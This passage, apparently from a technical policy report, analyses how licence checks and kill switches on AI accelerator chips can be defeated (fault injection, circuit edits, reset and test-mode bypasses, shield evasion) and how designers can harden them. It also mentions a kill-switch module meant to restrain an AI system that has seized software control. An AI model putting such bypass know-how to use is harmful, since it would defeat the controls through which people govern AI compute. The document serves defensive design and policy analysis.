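| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Circuit edits, microprobing and full reverse engineering | Leave evidence that someone can later detect |

The division is useful because asking whether a chip is tamper-proof is too vague without specifying the attacker. Ansari also writes that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors", but gives no calculation to support this.

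The claim is too strong for a chip that needs one edit. At a 90% yield and eight hours of preparation per chip, 5,000 unlocked chips would cost about $50 million, including the analysis. At the same yield, a technician would have to spend about 13 weeks on each chip before the cost per working chip reached $100,000. The claim is much more plausible if the process destroys most chips or each chip needs a great many edits.

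The two estimates therefore differ widely because of unstated assumptions about failure rates and job length. The founder's figure makes no allowance for failed edits, while Ansari's conclusion holds only if edits fail very often or the job takes a very long time. Knowing the hourly price of a FIB or how many instruments a state can buy would not resolve the difference.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. If a state's agents insert a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, every chip in the production run contains it, and the state doesn't have to open any of them. An importing state may be unable to infiltrate the manufacturer's supply chain, but if it can, the cost per chip is close to zero.

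### Cheaper ways in

Unlocking a chip costs as much as the cheapest attack that works. An attacker has no reason to pay for a circuit edit if briefly disturbing the power supply gets past the same check. Disturbing the supply is a form of fault injection, in which the attacker uses a voltage change, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light, timed to make a running chip skip an instruction or misread a value.

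Several teams attacked the same product in the 2024–2025 contest to break the RP2350 microcontroller, which makes their methods unusually easy to compare. Keysight describes five attacks, of which four used fault injection and one needed a focused ion beam (FIB).

| Attacker | Method | Result | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage | The chip misread its security settings and turned debugging back on | Well under $1,000 of equipment |
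| Marius Muench | Voltage | The chip restarted in a mode that runs unverified code | "Relatively inexpensive" equipment |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The chip checked the signature on one program and ran another | Under €1,000 for a home-built laser system |
| Hextree, a security firm | Electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock a protected part of its memory | None given |
| IOActive | FIB | The team read the antifuses directly | $400 to $600 an hour with an operator |

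The number of successful attacks depends on how they are grouped. *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) supplies code for five separate attacks on the chip's start-up software, and the main paper also lists the FIB readout. Either way, most of them left the die's wiring unchanged.

None of the fault attacks broke the signature mathematics. Courdesses, for example, left the signature check intact and made the chip apply it to the wrong program. A licence check has similar weak points, because the chip has to load the licence, verify it and act on the result. A fault at any of these steps might have the same effect as a valid licence. Keysight says that even 20 lines of code can contain about 20 places where a fault would help an attacker.

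The equipment prices leave out the labour behind the first successful attack. In *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*, Muench calls his attack "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Most of that work only has to be done once, because other attackers can repeat a fault after someone has found the right moment to inject it. They can also automate it with a modchip, a small added circuit that injects the fault each time the device starts. Keysight says modchips typically cost less than $100. At $100 each, 10,000 would cost $1 million, and the attacker should ruin far fewer chips because he doesn't have to cut into the silicon.

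A modchip for an accelerator would probably cost more than one for the RP2350, because the accelerator's electrical supply is far more powerful and complicated. The accelerator's designers can also have the chip run the check several times and compare the answers, so that one fault isn't enough. Still, the RP2350 had voltage-glitch detectors, and Hextree found that a significant share of glitches got past them even at their most sensitive setting. Hextree's attack on the memory lock needed two precisely timed faults, so requiring a second fault doesn't always stop an attacker.

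Physical attacks also seem to be getting cheaper. A participant in Semiconductor Engineering's discussion *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* said something that once cost $5,000 now costs $100 or $200. The remark is too vague to use in a cost model, but Courdesses's laser system is a concrete example of the same trend. Attackers with access to a server may not need to touch the processor die. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute physical attack that leaves several leading confidential-computing systems untrustworthy.

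### Attacks with no cost per chip

A modchip still has to go on every board, but a software bypass or a shared key needs no physical work after the first success, so the total cost barely depends on N, the number of chips. If finding such a bypass took the whole $20 million, it would cost $2,000 a chip across 10,000 chips and $200 a chip across 100,000. Making one edit on each of 100,000 chips would cost about $614 million, even with a 90% yield and eight hours of preparation.

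An expensive invasive attack can reveal a cheap bypass, for instance when a firmware key read from a destroyed chip exposes a flaw in the licence check. If the chips share a licence secret, the cost of reading it is likewise spread over the whole fleet. A low success rate matters little in either case, because the owner needs to succeed only once.

The manufacturer can fix a flaw in firmware, but an owner who has already escaped the licence check has no reason to install the fix. A regulator can refuse new licences to chips with old firmware, but this only puts pressure on owners who still need licences. If the flaw is in start-up code built permanently into the chip, the manufacturer can't replace that code in chips it has already sold.

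Reusable methods also spread to weaker attackers. A company that could not afford a $20 million research programme can use a leaked bypass developed by a state, or buy a modchip based on another team's months of work. Ansari's tiers describe what each kind of attacker can do alone, so a defence that is good enough against companies today may fail once a better-funded attacker's method becomes public.

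Designers should therefore remove shared secrets and test the licence code thoroughly before they spend much on making circuit edits harder. If the cheapest attack is a software flaw that works on every chip, doubling the cost of a FIB edit adds nothing to the price of unlocking 10,000 of them. The number of edits and the share of chips that survive them matter only once an attacker has to work on each chip separately.

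## Spreading the licence check across the chip

If a licence check's result travels on one wire, an attacker can bypass the check with a single circuit edit, however strong its cryptography. In 2025 Petrie proposed the embedded off-switch, which puts thousands of complete checks on every chip. Each check, which Petrie calls a security block, controls a small piece of circuitry that the chip needs for its ordinary work. An attacker therefore has to defeat the blocks one after another, without damaging the chip around them, rather than find the single weak point that is normally enough.

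Petrie designed this chiefly to stop a secret project with a billion dollars but no state backing from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to hold off a state that attacks openly.

### What a block does

When the chip powers up, every block's allowance is zero, so the logic it controls won't run. Each block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for each nonce, and the block checks the signature with the regulator's public key. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its logic until another licence arrives.

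Petrie chose this arrangement, known as a deadman's switch, because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" command to a shielded chip in an unknown building. The controller that carries nonces and licences needs no special protection, because tampering with it can only stop licences from arriving.

Old licences are useless unless a nonce repeats. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

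The public key is part of the chip's fixed wiring, so the owner has no secret to read and no fuses to rewrite. But the regulator can't replace the key either, so anyone who stole the matching private key could license those chips for as long as the chips worked. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch, which would limit how many chips a stolen key could license but require the factory to change a mask for each batch.

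The logic a block controls can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address. Designers could put blocks where signals arrive earlier than they need to.

A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. With the random number generator, the whole block stays under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this budget "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and defences against an attacker who measures the chip's power use. The power defences are largely unnecessary here, because checking a signature with a public key involves no secret. Even if the detectors tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the transistors.

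### A thousand edits in a row

If each edit succeeds with probability p, and the chip is useful only if all k edits succeed, the chance of getting a useful chip is p<sup>k</sup>.

| Chance that one edit works | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker who must make 1,000 edits to each chip and wants half the chips to survive can fail on at most about one edit in 1,400. At 10,000 edits per chip, the limit is about one in 14,000.

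Beam time is a weaker obstacle. At an hour per edit, making 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips would take one instrument about 1,700 years, running 6,000 hours a year. A state could buy 330 instruments for about $170 million and finish in five years, but the chips would be old by then.

The formula treats the edits as independent, which is only roughly right. Damage and stray charge build up as the beam returns to the same die, so later edits may fail more often. But an attacker who repeats the same edit a thousand times per chip will get better at it and can automate much of the work.

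### Chips that work in part

The formula also assumes that one failure makes the chip worthless, but chip makers already sell dies with some parts switched off. For example, NVIDIA designed the H100's die with 144 processing cores, called streaming multiprocessors, and enables 132 of them in the main version.

Suppose a chip has 1,056 blocks, eight in each of 132 cores, and a failed edit ruins only the core it is in. If 99% of edits work, each core has a 92% chance of surviving all eight, and the attacker can expect about 122 working cores. By the strict formula, the same attacker would get a perfect chip once in about 40,000 attempts. With 76 blocks in each core, or about 10,000 on the chip, he could still expect about 61 working cores.

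Some failures will spread, for instance by shorting the power wiring. If one failed edit in ten disables the whole chip, about 35% of chips with 1,056 blocks survive, most of them with over 90% of their cores working. With 10,000 blocks, only 0.004% survive. The protection therefore depends heavily on how often a failed edit causes damage beyond the area around it, and nobody has published that rate.

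Petrie argues that a fault in any local part of an AI chip would make the whole computation faulty. This is true of a part that every calculation passes through, but firmware can leave a broken core idle. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature already divides a chip's cores, cache and memory into isolated partitions (Ma and Forzani, 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). A designer would get more protection from the same number of blocks by placing them where the chip has no spares, such as the circuits that hand out work to the cores. If 99% of edits work, an attacker who had to edit 100 blocks in such places would lose 63% of his chips.

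### Signals that reach every block

The blocks also have to be separate from one another, or one edit may unlock many of them. Petrie's paper does not discuss a shared reset, clock or test mode, and a careless implementation of any of these could defeat the design.

The allowance starts at zero only because a reset signal clears it. If one wire carried that signal to all the blocks and to nothing else, an owner could cut it, and every counter would then start at an arbitrary value. A counter for licences of 10<sup>15</sup> operations needs 50 bits, and its average starting value would allow about three days of use at two billion operations a second. The owner could then restart the chip to get another allowance. Designers can prevent this with little extra circuitry by storing the allowance twice, once with every bit inverted, and locking the block unless the two copies are exact inverses.

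A clock branch that fed only the counters would be another shared weakness. An attacker who stopped it after one valid licence would freeze every allowance until the next restart. Running each counter on the same clock as the logic it controls prevents this, because stopping the clock would also stop that logic.

Test mode is harder to secure. In this mode, factories link a chip's registers into long chains and shift test values through them. If the chains include the allowance registers, anyone who can turn on test mode can write an allowance into every block. Manufacturers can disable test mode before sale, but if a single fuse or signal disables it, an attacker needs to change only that fuse or signal. Leaving the allowance registers out of the chains is safer but makes faulty blocks harder to find. The factory also has to test the logic behind the blocks, so it needs either valid licences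 on the production line or a temporary bypass, which an attacker would look for first.

All the blocks share a power supply, so an owner can disturb many of them with one voltage glitch. Petrie replies that glitches are unreliable, that an attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits, and that blocks can make their checks at random times. But having many blocks protects the chip less against glitches than against a beam, because the attacker doesn't have to visit each block. An open block stays open while its allowance lasts, so if each glitch opened 1% of the blocks still locked, only 1% of all the blocks would be locked after 460 glitches.

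Petrie also suggests putting a glitch detector in each block that resets the allowance to zero, which is much stronger. If each glitch opens a share u of the locked blocks and resets a share d of the open ones, the open share settles at u ÷ (u + d). Even if the detectors miss half the glitches, so that d is 50%, a u of 1% leaves only about 2% of the blocks open, however long the owner continues. But the detectors must ignore the ordinary electrical noise of a 700-watt processor, or they will lock out paying customers.

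The random number generators can also be attacked through the power supply. Theodore Markettos and Simon Moore of Cambridge showed in 2009 that a signal fed into the supply can synchronise the generators' ring oscillators and make their output much less random. If nonces began to repeat, old licences would work again. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block, which would help most if the sources responded differently to the same disturbance.

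### Work that avoids the blocks

An owner might rewrite his software to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that several blocks control every path for calculation or data. That is a large audit for an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. It must include even paths that carry little traffic in normal use, because one of them may be enough for an owner who has no other.

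Simulations by Ma and Forzani at Princeton show that the blocks' effect depends heavily on which parts of the chip they control. The researchers modelled an NVIDIA A100 running language-model calculations and cut back parts of its memory system. They looked separately at prefill, when a model reads the prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer one piece at a time.

| Change to the simulated chip | Effect on prefill | Effect on decode |
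|---|---|---|
| Shared (L2) cache cut to an eighth, by reducing its associativity | 80% slower | Almost none |
| Delay in reaching that cache raised eightfold | Almost none | 80% slower |
| Clock of the on-chip network cut to an eighth | 87% slower | Smaller than on prefill |

An owner whose edits had unlocked everything but the cache might therefore still be able to use the chips to generate answers. Training processes large batches of data, so it is probably more like prefill and would lose more performance.

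The easiest places to add controls may not be the best ones for Petrie's purpose. Ma and Forzani favour the memory system partly because finer control of the cores would mean redesigning the circuits that schedule and issue instructions. Clocks are easier to control and affect nearly all work, but each clock serves a whole subsystem, so a block that controlled one would give the attacker a single valuable target. Spreading blocks through the cores would force the attacker to make more edits, but it would also require the most redesign.

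### One flaw in ten thousand copies

Ten thousand copies of a licence check give no more protection than one if they all share the same flaw. In 2022 the security researcher Neil Madden disclosed that recent versions of the Java programming platform accepted a digital signature consisting of two zeros as valid for any message. The signature scheme was ECDSA, which Petrie proposes for the main block design. The mathematics of ECDSA was sound, but Java's software omitted a simple check. If every block had the same flaw, an owner could unlock the whole chip by sending it zeros.

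Java's maintainers fixed the fault with an update, but a manufacturer can't update a circuit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws unless developers make a major effort to prevent them, and estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The difficulty of fixing flaws seems a better reason for caution than the size of the blocks. A check simple enough for several independent teams to verify completely would be better than one with extra features.

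Petrie proposes mixing block designs that use different algorithms, and giving the same design several physical layouts. The mix needs to be fairly even. If 9,900 blocks shared a flaw and 100 did not, an attacker who exploited the flaw would need to edit only the other 100, and at 99% success per edit would succeed on 37% of chips.

Copying also makes the blocks easier to find. In what logic-locking researchers call a removal attack, the attacker finds the wire through which the lock acts on the rest of the chip and replaces it with a constant 0 or 1. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) treats finding the wire as the crucial step. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) describes tapping the signals just before the lock's output gates, which recovers the original function without the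 key. If a chip has thousands of identical blocks, an attacker who finds the right wires in one can then search the netlist for the same structure.

An attacker who only wants to copy the design can use a computer to remove 10,000 locks from a netlist almost as easily as one. An owner of finished chips has to make the change physically, in every block of every chip. The embedded off-switch therefore does not stop a state that can manufacture the copied design.

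Someone inside the supply chain could also add a hidden signal that opens all the blocks at once. Petrie would audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to check for changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommends layering several, with the most effort going to the most critical chips.

### Counters, secret keys and shared secrets

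Petrie also sketches three kinds of block that avoid particular parts of the main design. All three use antifuses, so IOActive's success in reading antifuse memory is relevant to them.

The first needs no random number generator, because its nonce combines the block's ID with the number of licences the block has used. The block burns one antifuse for each licence, so daily licences over five years need fewer than 2,000 bits. An owner gains nothing by reading this memory, since none of it is secret. But writing to it takes a high voltage, probably from a charge pump that several blocks share. An owner who disabled the pump could stop the count from rising and reuse a licence. A block could guard against this by reading the antifuse back and rejecting the licence if the bit hadn't changed.

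The second protects against quantum computers, which may one day break common public-key schemes. Each block holds a 256-bit secret key, the regulator keeps a copy, and both use the AES cipher to make and check licences. This introduces secret keys that an attacker could steal. Ansari thinks commercially available tools could carry out power measurements against small AES circuits, and such measurements leave the chip working. An attacker could also steal the regulator's copy. The keys for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

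The third uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. The block's nonce picks 50 positions, and a valid licence must give the bits stored there. With monthly licences and some restarts, the block would use about 100 licences in five years. They would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical new challenge and would have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) possible combinations. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each guess, so trying them all would take about a year.

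That estimate assumes that the attacker has to answer a typical challenge. If he can discard a challenge and ask for another, he can wait for one in which he already knows most of the bits. Petrie's delay applies to new nonces too, but it adds only a second for each. The table gives rough times under different rules. The last column allows for repeated positions in the licences, which leave about 3,940 bits revealed on average.

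| Rule the block enforces | 5,000 bits revealed | 3,940 bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker must answer a typical challenge, with unlimited guesses | 1 year | 42 years |
| Every wrong guess brings a new challenge | 6 weeks | 4 years |
| The attacker may guess again or ask for a new challenge | 3 hours | 1 day |

Under the last rule, the attacker with 5,000 bits rejects about 2,100 challenges until he finds one with at most 13 unknown bits, then tries up to 8,192 combinations. He can also attack all the blocks on a chip at the same time. Blocks should therefore issue a new challenge after every wrong guess, and the secret should be longer. But at the density of the RP2350's antifuse memory, 10,000 blocks with 10,000 bits each would take up about 79 mm², nearly a tenth of the H100's die. Newer antifuses should be smaller, but this kind of block still looks practical only as a minority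 in a mix of block types.

Antifuse readout weakens the second and third kinds, but it destroys the chip, so it is a serious threat only if chips share secrets. Petrie recommends making every secret unique.

### What chip makers would have to accept

The p<sup>k</sup> calculation also works against the manufacturer. If one block in a million fails during a chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will have at least one fail, and if one in 100,000 fails, nearly 10% will. The manufacturer could let chips run with a few dead blocks, but an attacker would benefit from the same tolerance. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the methods that make other ready-made circuit blocks reliable to work here too.

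Petrie also acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical design of a chip, even though they take up little space. Engineers would have to fit thousands of them around existing circuits, check the timing of each path they affect and test them all. These tasks are familiar, but they come at the stage when a delay to one part delays the whole product.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day would need two billion signatures a day, or 23,000 a second. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is enough for some 600 blocks; a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes each time. Operators who keep their data centres off the internet may object to sending nonces out, since an outsider can't easily tell random numbers from disguised stolen data. If the regulator lost every copy of its keys, the chips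 would stop permanently, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places.

Customers may dislike the idea even if it works well, and NVIDIA opposes it. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, quotes the company as wanting "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A manufacturer that opposes the idea is unlikely to do the design work unless a government requires it or makes it a condition of sale.

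### Prototypes and follow-ups in 2026

By June 2026 Petrie and Peter Drotos had an online repository called *Security Block Architecture*, which Ma and Forzani cite. Nobody appears to have announced a manufactured chip that contains the blocks. Axios' September survey, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), describes a commercial product that cuts off AI agents' credentials, but presents chip-level operating licences as a proposal from 2024.

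The closest public prototype takes nearly the opposite approach. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a single module that disables or slows a processor when it receives an authenticated 64-byte command. Forzani wrote the module in a hardware description language and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and check a command in about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at two billion cycles a second. But the module acts only when it receives a command, so an owner could block the command, and it stores a secret key. It is meant to restrain an AI system that has taken control of the software but can't cut wires.

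Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip. Their work is more useful for showing that controls on parts of a processor can be small. They built four such controls from mechanisms that chip designers already use, with fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Petrie's blocks could use similar controls to slow the chip when a licence runs out, which customers might accept more readily than a sudden halt.

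None of this work measures how well the blocks resist editing with an ion beam. A small chip with a few hundred blocks would be enough for a first test, even if it were made on an older process. A failure-analysis laboratory could try to disable the blocks one by one and count how many edits failed and how many of those failures destroyed the whole chip.

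## Shields and sensors on the die

Spreading licence checks across a chip forces an attacker to make more edits. Designers can also add shields and sensors that make each edit harder or cause the chip to react to it. Smartcard makers developed many of these measures to stop thieves and pay-television pirates from reading keys. An accelerator's owner has better instruments than most of those pirates had, and often wants to change what the chip does rather than read a secret.

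### Active shields

Early smartcards relied on their tiny circuits, a thin glass coating and some epoxy for protection. STMicroelectronics introduced the first shield in 1995, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering. A sensor line zigzagged around grounded lines in the chip's top metal layer. If an attacker broke or shorted the sensor line, the chip detected the fault as soon as it powered up, then overwrote its keys.

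An attacker could get around this by holding the line at its normal voltage with a needle. An active shield makes that harder by sending changing signals through a mesh of wires. A pattern generator feeds bits into one end of the mesh, and a comparator at the other end raises an alarm if the bits that come out differ from the expected ones. A cut wire, or one held at a fixed voltage, delivers the wrong bits, and bridged wires disturb each other's signals. The generator and comparator need only ordinary logic, but the mesh takes up much of a wiring layer above everything it protects.

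The comparator doesn't detect a change in the route the bits take. An attacker with a FIB can therefore join two points on a mesh wire with new metal and then remove the stretch between them. He can also dig between the wires if the gap is wide enough. At an aspect ratio of 5 (the depth of a hole divided by its width at the top), a hole 1 micrometre deep needs an opening of only 200 nm. Alternatively, he can leave the mesh alone and fix the alarm signal at "no alarm", much as he would fix a licence decision at "valid".

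Anderson writes that meshes can greatly increase the cost of an attack, but that an unpowered mesh is straightforward to attack. Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip got past a mesh.

*Modeling an Asynchronous Circuit Dedicated to the Protection Against Physical Attacks* (Mateescu, Serwe and colleagues, 2020) formally analyses a shield patented by the French company Tiempo Secure. The shield sends a request down a chain of small circuits and waits for an acknowledgement, so a blocked link shows up as a missing reply. In the model, the shield detected every wire stuck at a constant value and, under realistic assumptions, every cut. It missed two of the six short circuits that an attacker could make around a link, because these only shortened the chain.

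Mateescu and colleagues consider those two shorts impossible in practice, since the wires run in different layers and joining them would damage the chip. This is doubtful if the attacker is a state, because FIB operators routinely connect wires in different layers. The analysis also covers only one change at a time. Knechtel warns more generally that formally secure defences against probing assume limits on the attacker, and that their guarantees no longer hold if an attacker exceeds those limits.

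### Analogue shields and probe detectors

An analogue shield measures a physical property of the mesh, such as its resistance or the time a signal takes to cross it. A bypass has to match the original wire electrically as well as carry the right bits. But Covic, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*, consider such shields unreliable because changes in the environment also affect the measurements. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a chip that warms by 50 degrees under load changes its mesh's resistance by about 20%. The change from a small bypass could easily be smaller than that and go unnoticed. Comparing neighbouring wires cancels much of the temperature effect, but hot spots on a busy accelerator would still leave some differences between them.

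Probe detectors sense the electrical load that a needle adds to a wire. A sensitive probe adds about 20 femtofarads of capacitance, the same as 100 micrometres of typical on-chip wire, and this slightly delays the signal. A detector can compare the delays of two similar wires and raise an alarm if one becomes slower. Designers can build it from standard cells, and it suits a short bus that carries a key. It covers only the wires connected to it, and it cannot detect optical probing, which adds no load.

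A related approach, the t-private circuit, splits each secret bit among several wires, so an attacker has to probe all of them at once. Covic and colleagues note that the area of these circuits grows faster than the number of probes they resist. The circuits hide secrets, so they do not protect a licence check whose only key is public.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes a sensor that would let one chiplet, a small die packaged alongside others, check its neighbours and the slab that connects them by measuring the impedance of their shared power wiring. The sensor uses digital circuits that measure tiny delays, which makes it attractive for a logic-only feature. But cutting one signal wire on an 80-billion-transistor die would probably change the impedance too little to notice. The method seems better suited to detecting a component that someone has added or replaced.

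### Light, voltage and clock sensors

Light makes transistors conduct. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson used a photographic flashgun on a microscope to cause faults in chosen transistors. A light sensor can raise an alarm during such an attack, because no light should reach a die inside a closed package. An attacker can respond by working in the dark or by aiming a narrow laser beam between the sensors. Anderson gives the size of a laser spot as about a micrometre, and an H100's die could fit some 800 million spots of that size, so densely covering a 1 mm² security region with sensors is more realistic than covering the whole die.

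In another smartcard attack, attackers slowed a card's clock until their electron microscopes could follow the voltages on its wires. Makers responded by adding clock detectors, circuits that reset the card when the clock ran too slowly. Cheap card readers had such erratic clocks that the detectors often raised false alarms, and makers eventually gave the cards internal clocks.

False alarms would cost more on accelerators. Suppose an alarm permanently disables a chip, and each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per day. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 36 a year, worth about $1.1 million at $30,000 each. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but miss more attacks. If an alarm only halted the chip temporarily, false alarms would cost customers less, but an attacker could keep trying indefinitely.

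A voltage sensor can detect an attack and still fail to protect the chip if the circuit that has to respond loses power first. The 2025 Chypnosis attack exploited this weakness on several programmable chips. It dropped the supply voltage so quickly that the chips' logic stopped before their sensors could trigger a response, while the stored data survived.

### Burying sensitive wires

Designers can put sensitive wires in the lowest layers and run working wires above them. An attacker who digs down from the front then risks cutting a wire the chip needs, which can make the chip fail even if no alarm is triggered. Koblah, Acharya and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* that today's design tools optimise for area, power and delay, so designers need a separate measure of how well a layout protects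 its wires.

The usual measure is exposed area, the part of the sensitive wires and cells that an attacker can reach from above. The simplest version counts whatever the layers above leave uncovered. A better version also accounts for how wide the attacker's hole has to be. Huanyu Wang and colleagues at the University of Florida used that version in iPROBE, a design flow that places sensitive circuits together and covers them with working wires, which must be too close together for the expected hole to fit between them. *SALSy* objects that the method becomes less effective as the number of sensitive wires grows, and notes that nobody had tested it on a manufactured chip.

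*SALSy* describes a fabricated 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits, each in an ordinary and a protected layout. The protected layouts used wider clock wires and kept sensitive wires low where possible, with thicker wires above them. The table compares each protected circuit with its ordinary version. Exposed area combines the scores for cells and wires. Active power is the extra power drawn in operation, and idle power is leakage.

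| Circuit | Exposed area remaining | Extra active power | Extra idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 43% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Camellia | 73% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| SEED | 80% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| CAST | 82% | 2.0% | 7.2% |

The protected circuits also took 31% to 40% less area, because they packed their cells more tightly. The overhead was therefore low, but three of the four circuits kept most of their exposed area. The researchers tested the function and power use of 20 chips but did not try to probe them.

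A score for exposed area can also mislead. The techniques began as an entry in a 2022 contest, in which four teams got a perfect score by covering the whole design with a single metal plate. An attacker could drill through such a plate without affecting the chip, and *SALSy* says it protects against none of the attacks in the contest. The contest's probing score also covered only attacks from the front.

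### The unprotected back

Shield meshes and buried wires on the front of a chip don't stop an attacker who comes through the back. Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013), in *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, gave the first public demonstration of fully invasive attacks by that route. They read decrypted data by probing a chip's data bus, and they edited the circuit to set its security fuses to values they chose.

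In *Security of the IC Backside*, a talk at a hackers' congress that December, Nedospasov explained that burying signals under many metal layers had made the back of the chip more attractive to attackers. He said chip vendors could do little about it. *Special session* (2021), a review of such attacks, found that several publications over two decades had shown them bypassing chips' protections.

According to an editorial in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, one reason defenders had struggled was that a backside shield has to connect to circuits on the front. Lining up the two sides is almost impossible, or very expensive with through-silicon vias (vertical wires through the die).

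In *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020) shielded the back of a 130 nm chip with a buried copper wire, which ran to and fro across the die and connected to the front through vias. A detector with three transistors and one latch sent a tiny current along the wire and raised an alarm if the current stopped. Dummy wires alongside it were held at a high voltage, so a clumsy attempt to bridge the wire would also trigger the alarm. The copper also blocked infrared lasers.

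The shield added only 0.0025% to the chip's size because the wire lay in otherwise unused silicon, but it required extra manufacturing steps. The gaps between wires were 10 micrometres across, too narrow for a standard probe needle but much wider than many FIB holes. Miki and colleagues expect future versions to be finer, which would be necessary to protect against circuit editing.

Such a shield may have to block very small holes. Covic and colleagues modelled backside probing at the 14, 10 and 7 nm nodes and calculated openings between 22 and 57 nm wide. At 7 nm, none of their modelled beams could contact two neighbouring single-fin transistors without shorting them, but the beams could do so with transistors of two to four fins, which carry more current. These results are geometric calculations and were not tested experimentally.

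Covic and colleagues also proposed an active shield for the back of the die, with a dense grid of vias carrying its signals. For an Intel server processor with a 322 mm² die, they estimated that the shield would need 518,000 vias, taking up 16% of the area. The same density on an H100 would need about 1.3 million vias and 130 mm². To get past the shield, an attacker would have to replace it with one that behaved the same but left room for a hole. They expect this to be difficult because adjusting the new wires' resistance also changes their capacitance. Nobody has tested this, because the shield has not been built.

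Other backside measures interfere with light. Knechtel mentions structures in the silicon that deflect or scramble signals. One proposal uses tiny pyramids to scatter the reflected light an attacker would measure, but a focused ion beam (FIB) can cut through them. Hard coatings such as silicon carbide or boron nitride slow down a FIB operator, who may damage the chip with built-up charge by working too fast. Power wiring on the back of the newest chips has a similar effect, though manufacturers put it there for other reasons.

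Sensors could also go in the package. *Goos-Hanchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) proposes an optical sensor sensitive enough to detect the removal of nanometres of material. Putting optical parts in an accelerator's package would be a much larger change than adding a circuit to the die.

### What the manufacturer has to change

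| Requirement | Measures | Main gap against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cells only | Probe, clock and voltage detectors, simple light sensors, impedance sensing, split secrets | Each covers only certain wires or conditions |
| Space in the wiring layers | Active and analogue shields, buried wires | The back stays open |
| A new process or packaging step | Backside shields, optical scramblers, hard coatings, package sensors | Few public tests, none of them on a recent accelerator |

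Only the measures in the top row fit easily into a logic-only feature. They can detect careless probing or a voltage glitch made with cheap equipment, which helps against weaker attackers, but most of them wouldn't detect a single wire cut while the chip was off. Shields and buried wires need no new process steps, but they take up space that the chip's own wiring could use. The backside measures protect against the route a state would most likely take, but they require the factory to change its process, which logic-only designs avoid.

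### From a smartcard to an accelerator

A smartcard's die covers up to 25 mm², because larger dies are more likely to break when the card bends. The H100's die is more than 30 times that size. A card also needs only power, reset, clock and serial connections, so a mesh can cover nearly the whole chip without blocking them.

An accelerator needs its top metal layers to distribute power. If the processor used all of an H100 module's 700 watts at about 0.8 volts, nearly 900 amperes would have to enter through the solder bumps and spread across those layers. A full shield would take space from the power wiring and need thousands of holes for the connections. Adding another metal layer would avoid some of this conflict but make every chip cost more.

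Cooling limits what designers can add to the back of the die, because anything there lies between the transistors and the heat sink. Copper conducts heat well, but Miki and colleagues thinned their silicon to 40 micrometres to build the shield, and silicon that thin would make an accelerator harder to cool. Their test circuit had about 200,000 gates, so it provides little evidence about cooling a 700-watt processor.

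Smartcards are also easy to replace. When pirates broke a pay-television card, the operator could send subscribers a new one quickly and cheaply. A regulator can't respond the same way when a state unlocks an accelerator.

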